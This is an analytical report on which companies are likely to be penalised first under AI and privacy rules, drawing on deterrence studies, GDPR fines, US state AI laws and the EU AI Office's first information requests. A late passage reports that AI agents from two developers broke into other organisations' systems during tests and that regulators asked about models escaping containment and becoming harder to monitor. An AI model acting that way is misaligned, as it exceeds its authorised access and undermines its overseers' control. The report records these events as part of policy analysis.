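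The mills reported their own pollution, and a recent fine gave them more reason to lie about it. If they had lied, they would probably have reported more violations when an inspector was present, but there was no significant difference. The natural end of an unusually bad spell is also unlikely to explain the improvement after a fine, since the average fine came more than five months after the violation and bad spells in the data faded within about three.

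A more serious weakness is that only eight of the regulators imposed any of the 24 fines. A regulator that starts fining mills may also be getting stricter in other ways, and the mills may be reacting to that. A literature review by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists general deterrence as strongly supported, but lists a finding about regulators' reputations as not conclusively shown.

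The setting also made a strong effect more likely. Each regulator oversaw an average of about nine of these mills, all with similar pollution to control, so when one paid a fine, the others knew what to check. A GDPR fine, by contrast, has to influence millions of firms that use data in very different ways.

### What managers remember

News of a penalty often doesn't reach the firms it is meant to warn. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan chose eight serious pollution cases that the EPA had publicised in 2000, then telephoned managers at 233 firms in the same industries and areas. Only 42% recognised the case from their own industry, but 89% could recall at least one fine on another company.

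The fines managers remembered were often large. Of the 107 who gave an amount, 43% named at least $1 million. But when managers were given a description of the case from their industry and asked to guess the fine, 68% of those who guessed were too low, by a factor of about ten.

About 63% of the firms said they had, at some point, acted on news of a penalty elsewhere. Most had reviewed their environmental programmes, and 32% had installed new equipment. The researchers estimate that only 10% to 20% had responded to the particular case they asked about. These are managers' own accounts, and managers responsible for compliance have reason to describe their firms as responsive.

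Managers who could describe specific cases were more likely to report that their firm had acted, but managers who thought detection and a fine more likely were not. This doesn't fit well with Becker's model, in which fines change behaviour by raising the perceived risk. The researchers suggest that most firms already intended to obey the law, and that news of a fine reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that competitors who cheated would be caught.

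A single case may also matter less than steady enforcement. In a survey by the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality, 14% of companies had made changes after hearing about penalties on other firms, and 38% after hearing about inspections. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers at chemical and electroplating plants and found that sustained inspection and enforcement influenced them far more than any single penalty. The paper mills' response also faded in the second year, so a first fine may do little lasting good unless others follow.

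### Web traffic after Google's fine

Miller and colleagues looked for a wider reaction to the €50 million fine that France imposed on Google in January 2019. They compared weekly EU and non-EU traffic to each of 1,104 websites registered outside the EU, from May 2018 to December 2019. After the fine, EU traffic fell by a further 5.1% relative to non-EU traffic.

The 105 sites whose EU market was France showed no extra fall. If websites or their users had been reacting to the French regulator in particular, we would expect the biggest change there. That suggests an EU-wide cause, such as press coverage that made people more aware of privacy. But the French estimate is very imprecise. Its margin of error runs from roughly a 9% extra fall to a 12% relative rise, so a substantial French effect is still possible.

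Miller and colleagues don't treat the 5.1% as proof that the fine had an effect. EU traffic had been falling since the GDPR took effect, and their model compares the periods before and after the fine without allowing for an existing trend. Over the 83 weeks they studied, a steady fall of an eighth of a percent per week would produce a difference of about 5% even if the fine had no effect. The difference could also reflect something else that happened across the EU at around the same time.

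Even if the fine did reduce traffic, that wouldn't show that websites had begun to obey the law. A site may lose visitors because it has stopped tracking people and its advertising works less well, but it may also lose them without changing anything, because they have become more worried about their privacy.

The same study also measures websites' behaviour more directly, by tracking the share of 4,385 sites that had ever used a recognised consent-management tool, software that asks visitors for permission to use their data. The share rose from 9.1% in August 2018 to 13.0% in December and 17.0% in April 2019. It grew at almost exactly the same pace after Google's fine as before it. Because the fine was largely about consent, one would expect a jump in the use of these tools if it had alarmed other websites.

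### Do firms ignore fines on firms unlike them?

Some people worry that fining giants makes small firms feel safe, and others worry that giants will ignore small fines on ordinary firms. These studies offer some clues, but none of them tests either idea directly.

Small firms probably hear about fines on giants, since managers remember the largest penalties best. About 70% of the facilities in Thornton and colleagues' survey had fewer than 100 employees. Larger firms were more likely to say they had acted on such news. Gunningham and colleagues found that small and medium-sized firms worried far more about enforcement than large ones did, so small firms may lack the money or staff to respond rather than feel safe.

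GDPR fines are so rare that a small firm may be right to feel safe. A hotel owner could conclude that a fine is unlikely without reading about Google.

Fines on paper mills averaged only $48,000, yet they seem to have changed what neighbouring mills did. Since the mills were large industrial plants, this is evidence that small fines can influence large firms. However, a mill can often avoid violations through better maintenance and closer attention, while a platform may have to give up a profitable way of selling advertising.

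Suppose obeying a rule costs a mill $20,000 and a platform €200 million, and a fine on another firm raises each company's estimate of its own risk of being fined from 5% to 50%. For a $48,000 fine, the mill's expected penalty rises from $2,400 to $24,000, so obeying is now cheaper. The platform will obey only if it expects a fine of more than €400 million.

It therefore matters whether large fines survive. If the platform expects a €1 billion fine to shrink as much as British Airways' did, it will plan for about €110 million. Paying that would be cheaper than obeying, even if the fine were certain. An order to change its practices would be harder to discount, and Amazon had complied with its order before the court annulled the fine.

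## Which companies that use AI are likely to be penalised first?

Most organisations covered by AI rules use AI they didn't build. The EU's AI Act calls them deployers, and they include employers that screen applicants with software they bought and shops whose cameras read customers' faces. There are many deployers, and thousands of local authorities will supervise them, much as under the GDPR. The first penalties for simple breaches, such as a missing label, therefore seem likely to go to small and mid-sized firms and public bodies. But nearly all the best-known cases over harmful uses of AI have involved large organisations.

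### What deployers in the EU must do

The AI Act sets different rules for providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, since 2 August 2026 deployers have had to tell people when a system reads their emotions or categorises them by their physical traits. They must also label deepfakes and any AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

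高 (2026) gives the example, in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, of a shop whose cameras analyse customers' expressions to choose which adverts to show them. The shop must put up a clear notice. Providers of existing image and text generators had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, but deployers got no extra time.

Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. A shop with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000.

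EU legislators have postponed the heavier duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate. Until December 2027, an employer won't break the act by failing to supervise its hiring software properly. But secretly using AI to read staff's emotions has been illegal since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The first cases against deployers will therefore probably be about missing notices and labels or banned uses.

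### Some 2,000 enforcers, not all of them ready

The Commission's AI Office supervises AI models, systems from the same provider as the underlying model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise nearly everything else. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* finds that they include a Greek recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira, because the act adds AI to the work of existing product regulators. Each authority with the power to fine could eventually issue a first fine, and those first fines would be a far better sample than the GDPR's.

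Many countries missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. By March 2026, the Commission's list had a contact point for only eight of the 27 member states (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). By mid-June, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, counted nine countries that had designated both required kinds of authority, 12 that were partly ready and six that had designated none. Germany's law, which put the Federal Network Agency in charge, took effect on 29 July, four days before enforcement began (Schäfer, *Bundesnetzagentur*).

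Even countries that look ready may not be. The institute counts Denmark among the nine because of a law that took effect in August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that the Danish ministry was still choosing supervisors a year later, after a bill on the subject lapsed because of an election. The 2025 law may cover only part of the AI Act. The head of Denmark's Data Ethics Council told B.T. that anyone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

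The first AI Act fine may therefore just come from a country that organised itself early. By 5 December 2026, the transparency duties had applied for 125 days. The GDPR had applied for the same length of time when Austria, which already had a working authority, took the first action on Miller and colleagues' list. A slow start to the AI Act would be weak evidence of how regulators intend to use it.

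Data protection authorities can already fine companies under the GDPR, so a deployer's first fine over AI may well come from them. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argues that these authorities usually matter more to German companies using AI than the Federal Network Agency does.

### Colorado, Texas and South Korea

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending, but replaced it before it took effect. The AI company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case. The governor signed a narrower law on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law requires transparency and gives consumers certain rights when software "materially influences" such a decision.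 The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it.

Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement of Colorado's AI rules as suspended and the litigation as continuing. In *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that many industries are exempt and that residents can't sue. For the first three years, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a problem before taking action. A warning sent on the day the law takes effect couldn't lead to a case before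 March 2027, and a company that fixed the problem in time would avoid one. The first companies penalised will therefore be those that failed to act on a warning, as in California's early privacy cases.

In October, the Colorado attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that such a statement isn't binding. It may constrain enforcement even less than usual because Colorado elected a new attorney general, Jena Griswold, in November (Law360, *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*).

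Texas's AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. Government agencies must tell people when they are dealing with AI. The attorney general is again the only enforcer and must give companies 60 days to fix violations. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't.

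Since January, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned them from using it to discriminate (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Since October, employers announcing mass layoffs in Connecticut have had to disclose whether AI was involved.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on AI in sensitive areas such as lending. The ministry in charge is putting off most investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Later fines won't be large, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,400) for failing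 to label AI output, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*.

The Korean ministry can still act during the grace period if AI causes serious harm, such as a death or a violation of human rights. If it does, the first case will be exceptional, and ordinary companies will learn little from it about their own risk.

### The first cases came under older laws

American regulators have used existing laws to pursue companies over AI. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, accused iTutorGroup of setting its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, turned away more than 200 qualified applicants this way in 2020. One of them found out by applying again with the same details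 but a later date of birth and getting an interview offer. In August 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants.

Lawyers often call this the first AI discrimination settlement, although software can compare an age with a cut-off without AI. Once someone noticed the rule, its simplicity made the case easy to prove.

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Reuters reported on the cameras in 2020. The FTC later alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. In December 2023, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, but paid no fine.

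In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's lending model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair effects.

Other early cases were about what companies said their AI could do. In September 2024, the FTC announced five AI cases together. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, and agreed to pay $193,000. Three cases were against sellers of schemes that promised people income from online shops with the help of AI. The fifth was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, but the FTC cancelled that order in December 2025.

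In the same month as the FTC's announcement, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a severe error rate below one in 100,000, which the attorney general said was probably inaccurate. Pieces agreed to be more open about accuracy but paid nothing. Strictly speaking, DoNotPay and Pieces are providers, and their cases resemble the SEC's against small investment advisers that exaggerated their AI.

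| Target | Date | Issue | Large? | Prominent? | How the case began | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup | Aug 2023 | Rejecting older applicants | Yes | No | Complaint | $365,000 |
| Rite Aid | Dec 2023 | False facial matches | Yes | Yes | Unknown | None |
| Pieces | Sep 2024 | Claims about accuracy | No | No | Attorney general's investigation | None |
| DoNotPay | Sep 2024 | Claims about legal skill | No | No | Unknown | $193,000 |
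| Earnest | Jul 2025 | Unfair lending model | Yes | No | Unknown | $2.5 million |

The table lists iTutorGroup and Earnest as large because iTutorGroup is part of the Chinese insurer Ping An's group and Earnest is part of the American loan company Navient's. All three companies accused of treating people badly with software were large, while the two accused of exaggerating were small. Small start-ups make many exaggerated claims, and these are easy to spot.

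European authorities have also fined organisations under the GDPR for how they used AI. Sweden's first GDPR fine was over a school's use of facial recognition to take attendance. In 2021, Spain fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning shoppers' faces, and Italy fined Foodinho, a food delivery company, €2.6 million over the algorithms that managed its riders. Hungary fined Budapest Bank about €650,000 in 2022 for using software to judge callers' emotions. In January 2024, Italy fined the city of Trento €50,000 for using AI to analyse recordings from street cameras and microphones.

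These five targets were also all large, if Foodinho is counted with its parent, Glovo. Two were public bodies. But the list covers well-known cases, so it probably leaves out small firms whose fines went unnoticed abroad.

Some companies may face private lawsuits before regulators penalise them. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI in California, alleging that it secretly scored candidates for employers. Eightfold supplies the software, but employers that use it have reason to follow the case.

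### New York City waited for complaints

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of an AI law whose regulator relies on complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), if software largely makes or steers a hiring or promotion decision, the employer must have an independent auditor check it every year for unequal results by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day. According to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023 and invites people to report employers that skip these steps.

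New York City's consumer protection department received only two complaints in two years under the city's law on hiring software, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Austria, which has roughly as many people as the city, received more than 1,600 complaints in the GDPR's first year. The GDPR covers nearly every use of personal data, but that difference in scope alone can't explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

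In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the department's work. The auditors made 12 test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and only three reached the department. At that rate, two complaints would correspond to about eight attempts, so the faulty helpline explains only a small part of why so few people complained.

Job seekers are often unaware that AI is screening them, according to the comptroller's statement reproduced in 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A rejected applicant would have to know about both the software and the law before complaining.

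The department also missed possible breaches in material it had reviewed. It found one problem in the bias audits that 32 companies had posted online, while state auditors who reviewed the same 32 companies found at least 17 possible problems. If each was at a different company, more than half the sample may have broken the law. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

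Outsiders also struggle to identify violations. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about the software. This didn't show that the others were breaking the law, because an employer doesn't need an audit if it gives the software's score no more weight than other criteria and doesn't let it overrule a human. Only the employer knows whether that is true. An employer that uses the software but posts nothing looks the same as one that doesn't use it, while an employer that posts a poor audit gives investigators something to criticise.

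The city has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* tells employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Better handling of complaints won't help much if few people complain. The department has also promised to interview employers and ask for software demonstrations where appropriate. This is more useful because it would make the department a little more like a bank regulator, which can find breaches that customers never notice.

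### Will the GDPR's pattern repeat?

A small, local company may be penalised first because only about 0.2% of EU enterprises are large, and a local authority mostly deals with local organisations. Many breaches of the current AI Act rules also involve something the public can see, such as a campaign video without a label, so a rival business or an annoyed viewer can report a small company as easily as a famous one. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints from individuals an "essential contribution" to enforcement.

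However, large organisations are probably more likely to use AI in the ways that the rules cover. If they were three times as likely as other firms to do so, and every deployer had an equal chance of being fined first, the first fine would still go to a large firm less than 1% of the time. If the chance instead depended on the number of people affected, with employment as a rough measure, the same threefold difference would raise the chance of a large firm being fined first from 37% to about 64%. The GDPR's first fines on businesses roughly followed the number of people affected, so large deployers could well be fined first more often than not.

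Which companies are penalised first probably depends on the type of breach. A missing label on a deepfake is visible and easy to prove, so the first fines for it could easily go to a small advertising agency or a local political party. A town hall is another plausible target, though each EU country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. Biased software is much harder to spot from a single decision. It is easier to detect when one organisation makes thousands of similar decisions, because there is enough data for a statistical test and there are more people who might compare how they were treated.

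Even then, someone has to investigate the company. Rite Aid's customers could tell that something was wrong when employees confronted them, but a borrower whom Earnest turned down couldn't see how its model had treated other applicants. Without inspections, regulators will mostly find the cases that a journalist, an insider or an unusually persistent applicant exposes.

The EU's postponed rules should make complaints more likely, because from December 2027 deployers of high-risk AI will generally have to tell people when it helps make decisions about them. The extra complaints will mainly be against organisations that obey that rule, since an employer that keeps quiet about its software will still be hard to catch.

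## Which AI model developers are likely to be penalised first?

European regulators have fined AI developers under privacy law since 2022. The EU's AI Act sets rules specifically for model developers, and the European Commission has been able to fine them under it since 2 August 2026. By early December it had only asked companies questions. It has confirmed questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety, but most of the companies it asked about copyright must be much less well known. The Commission may well open its first formal case against a famous developer, but its first fine seems more likely to go to an obscure one that failed to publish a document or answer a letter.

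### Cases under older laws

| Target | Authority | Date | Sum | How the case began | Large? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Italy, Greece, France, Netherlands | 2022 to 2024 | About €96 million in all | Mostly complaints | No |
| OpenAI | Italy | Dec 2024 | €15 million | Own initiative, after a data leak | Yes |
| Luka (Replika) | Italy | 2025 | €5 million | Own initiative, after press reports | No |
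| OpenAI | Florida | Jun 2026 | Lawsuit only | Attorney general's investigation | Yes |

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces, which it built from photographs copied from the web. Italy fined it €20 million in early 2022, Greece and France each fined it the same amount later that year, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France also charged it €5.2 million for ignoring an order. Britain fined it £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled that fine a year later, ruling that the regulator lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal disagreed in 2025.

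Clearview had only a few dozen employees, but a newspaper investigation had made it notorious in 2020, and by 2022 its database held more than 20 billion images. A regulator guided only by the number of people affected would have picked it early. Collecting the fines is harder, because Clearview has no office in the EU.

In March 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis, failing to report the leak and having no age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy over the period. A court in Rome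 suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later.

No AI product was more visible than ChatGPT in 2023, although Google and Meta were far bigger than OpenAI. Italy could also act alone because OpenAI, like Google in 2019, did not yet have a lead authority. OpenAI later set up its European headquarters in Dublin, and the Italian authority passed the rest of the file to Ireland.

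Luka is a small American company whose chatbot, Replika, acts as a friend or romantic partner. The Italian authority blocked Replika in February 2023, after press reports and its own tests suggested that children could easily use the chatbot and get unsuitable replies. The authority fined Luka €5 million two years later.

Florida's case against OpenAI relies on a general law against deceptive trade practices and on the old doctrine of public nuisance. The complaint by the Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and collected children's data without parental oversight. It also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The complaint lists so many harms that the case is hard to tie to a single event. It draws heavily on OpenAI's advertisements and press coverage,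 which an investigator could collect without access to the company's systems.

Florida sued five months before its election for attorney general, so publicity may have been a motive. But as with the Texas case against Allstate, an official with no interest in publicity might have chosen the same target. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13.

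Two of these three companies were small, so size doesn't explain the choices. All three companies' products had already been in the news. This pattern may partly reflect which cases people remember, but it fits how privacy regulators usually find cases.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that puts one on the EU market, wherever it is based. Commission guidelines use a rough threshold of 10²³ computing operations in training to identify these models, which covers many that are little known outside the industry. Above 10²⁵ operations, the act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

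*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) sets out three basic duties for all developers of general-purpose models. They must keep certain documentation for regulators and for the companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The Commission has provided a template for the summary.

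The act exempts free open-source models from most of the documentation requirements, unless they pose systemic risk. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The summary is one of the few duties that apply to nearly every developer, and the only one of the three that anyone can check by looking at a website.

According to Wilson Sonsini, developers generally have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the rules. A small company still selling a single model from 2024 is safe from penalties until then, while a developer that releases a new model every few months is already exposed. This makes early cases somewhat more likely to involve the most active developers, which tend to be the best known.

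Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent developer that hasn't signed. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more, and that non-signatories can expect more requests and will have to explain themselves in more detail.

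### From a question to a fine

The AI Office has powers designed to escalate. Christoph describes three, with fines behind them:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can ask for access to the model, including the source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing.
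3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem. In extreme cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, it would be €300,000, so the €15 million limit applies. A fine at that limit would be 150% of the start-up's turnover, and the Commission would struggle to justify it because the act requires fines to be proportionate.

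Article 101 of the act sets the same 3% limit for ignoring a request or refusing access to a model as for any other breach by a model developer, although Christoph gives a lower limit for these failures, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. On paper, then, a company can't lower its maximum fine by staying silent. The same article allows a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Luxembourg lost its €746 million fine on Amazon over this test, but the Commission knows about it from the start.

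A developer that ignored the Commission's letter would risk a fine only if it also failed to answer a further request, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission works in much the same way in competition cases, where a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, but the Commission can fine it for giving a misleading answer.

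A developer can also try to avoid a finding against it by offering to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Large developers have good reason to make such an offer, since they will be dealing with the AI Office for years, as banks do with their examiners. The first formal result against a famous developer could therefore be a set of binding promises and no fine.

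The AI Office also has more freedom to choose its cases than most privacy regulators, because it will probably receive far fewer complaints. The Commission has opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with developers and a channel for companies that build on their models, but its complaint tool for the general public covers AI systems, not the models underneath them. The Office's early choices should therefore reveal more about its priorities.

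### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. In the requests, the Office assumed that developers had by then checked whether the rules applied to them, written their documentation and appointed an EU representative. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

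Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described two sets of questions to Euractiv that week.

| Subject | Recipients | Why these companies | What the Office asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Some developers of the most advanced models | The Office had not already been in close contact with them | How they stop people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside testers, how they respond to outside safety advice and how they monitor use |
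| Copyright and transparency | More than 30 companies | They had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions | How they comply with EU copyright rules |

The copyright requests resemble California's sweep of online shops, which led to the Sephora case. An official can find a missing training summary by checking what a developer has published, and a developer that has ignored an informal question is an obvious candidate for enforcement. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers published only sketchy summaries or none.

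Virkkunen named no recipients in August, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately say whether they had received a request. On 1 September she wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). In October she identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

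It isn't clear which questions the Chinese companies received, or how many companies received both sets. Euractiv reports that "more than 30" companies were asked about copyright, while Inside IT gives that figure as the total number of recipients.

OpenAI and Anthropic had attracted attention because their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Both had also signed the code of practice. Signing may earn a developer more trust when nothing has gone wrong, but it didn't spare either company formal questions after a public incident.

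By late November the Office had contacted both companies again. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. Members of the scientific panel helped write the questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

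The Commission's requests for information do not establish that any developer is at fault, although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes them as an investigation and the Commission refers to its "first enforcement actions". By 5 December, 103 days after the first letters, the Commission had not publicly announced a formal proceeding, a compulsory evaluation or a fine against any model developer under the AI Act. The Grok investigation falls under the Digital Services Act.

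The Commission has sounded tougher than this record. In September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the AI Office says it prefers "technical compliance dialogues" as a first step, according to Wilson Sonsini. Virkkunen's reason for leaving some developers out of the safety requests fits that preference. A developer that talks to the Office may never receive a formal letter, so the absence of a request doesn't show that the Office has overlooked or favoured it.

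### About 40 people for more than 30 companies

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the 40 have technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36. The counts may differ because they come from different dates or cover slightly different groups.

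Either figure is little more than one person per company that received a request. Christoph calls the Office significantly under-resourced and contrasts it with the Commission's team for online platforms, which is larger and could draw on years of competition cases. Christoph also cites a report in which the non-profit Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the number in the present safety unit.

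A small staff can still bring a case against a very large developer. If such a case takes ten staff-years, as in the earlier model of a regulator's choice, and lasts two years, it would occupy five people full time, or about an eighth of a 40-person unit. The Office could manage one such case, perhaps two, while the rest of the unit read other developers' documents, but it could not take on all the leading developers at once.

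### A prominent case or a simple one?

Those who want early, visible action argue that developers are deciding now how seriously to take the act. Before the powers took effect, Christoph wrote that the Office's first months would shape how much developers invest in compliance. He points to the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened early cases against X and other large platforms. None led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks the platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission began asking questions.

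That may be right, but he gives no measurements. In the study of American paper mills, which is the best evidence on the point, formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect on other mills. If AI developers behave like mill owners, a year of letters will have little effect on them.

Three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, want the Commission to follow its requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. In their open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, they also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. This is a good argument for evaluating a leading model soon, whether or not a fine follows.

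A safety case would almost certainly be against a large developer, because the safety duties apply only to the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious candidates. Both can afford to contest every point, starting with whether the act covers incidents during internal testing, which lawyers dispute. The US government's loss in the sugar case of 1895 shows the risk of suing a notorious company before knowing whether the law covers its conduct.

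The alternative is to start with something easy to prove.

| First case | Likely target | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Poor safety practices | A large, famous developer | Disputes over what the law covers and requires |
| Missing training summary | A small or medium-sized developer, probably outside the code | The developer can publish one before the Commission decides |
| Vague training summary | Any developer, including the largest | Nobody has settled what "sufficiently detailed" means |
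| Unanswered request | A small developer based outside the EU | Collecting the fine |

A missing summary is close to the ideal first case for a cautious regulator. The breach is visible, the Commission has published a template, and a developer that still hasn't filled it in after a formal request can hardly claim it wasn't negligent. A vague summary would make a much worse first case, because the parties would argue over how much detail is enough, and large developers would have strong reasons to fight it.

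There aren't 30 household names among model developers, so most recipients of the copyright questions must be fairly obscure. If six of 30 were famous and all were equally likely to leave the questions unanswered, the chance that the first to do so was famous would be one in five. If the famous ones were half as likely to leave them unanswered, because they have larger legal departments, the chance would fall to one in nine.

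Developers that have not signed the code are more exposed to such a case. They can expect more requests and must find their own way to show that they comply, which is harder for a company with no legal team. This is less of a problem for Meta, which has many lawyers and long experience of answering the Commission. Small companies outside the EU may think the law doesn't apply to them and ignore the Commission, as 4chan ignored Ofcom.

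The Commission is clearly paying attention to non-EU developers. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission has written to Chinese companies, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones. Anyone can download the Chinese models. If the developer of one ignored a fine, the Commission could order it to withdraw the model, but people would keep the copies they already had.

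Politics is a weaker reason to expect the same outcome. A fine on a large American developer would bring pressure from Washington, as the fine on X did, and a fine on a European start-up would be awkward for an office that must also promote European AI. A little-known developer from elsewhere would have fewer defenders. However, there is no evidence that the Commission thinks like this, and a fine it could never collect would make the act look ineffective.

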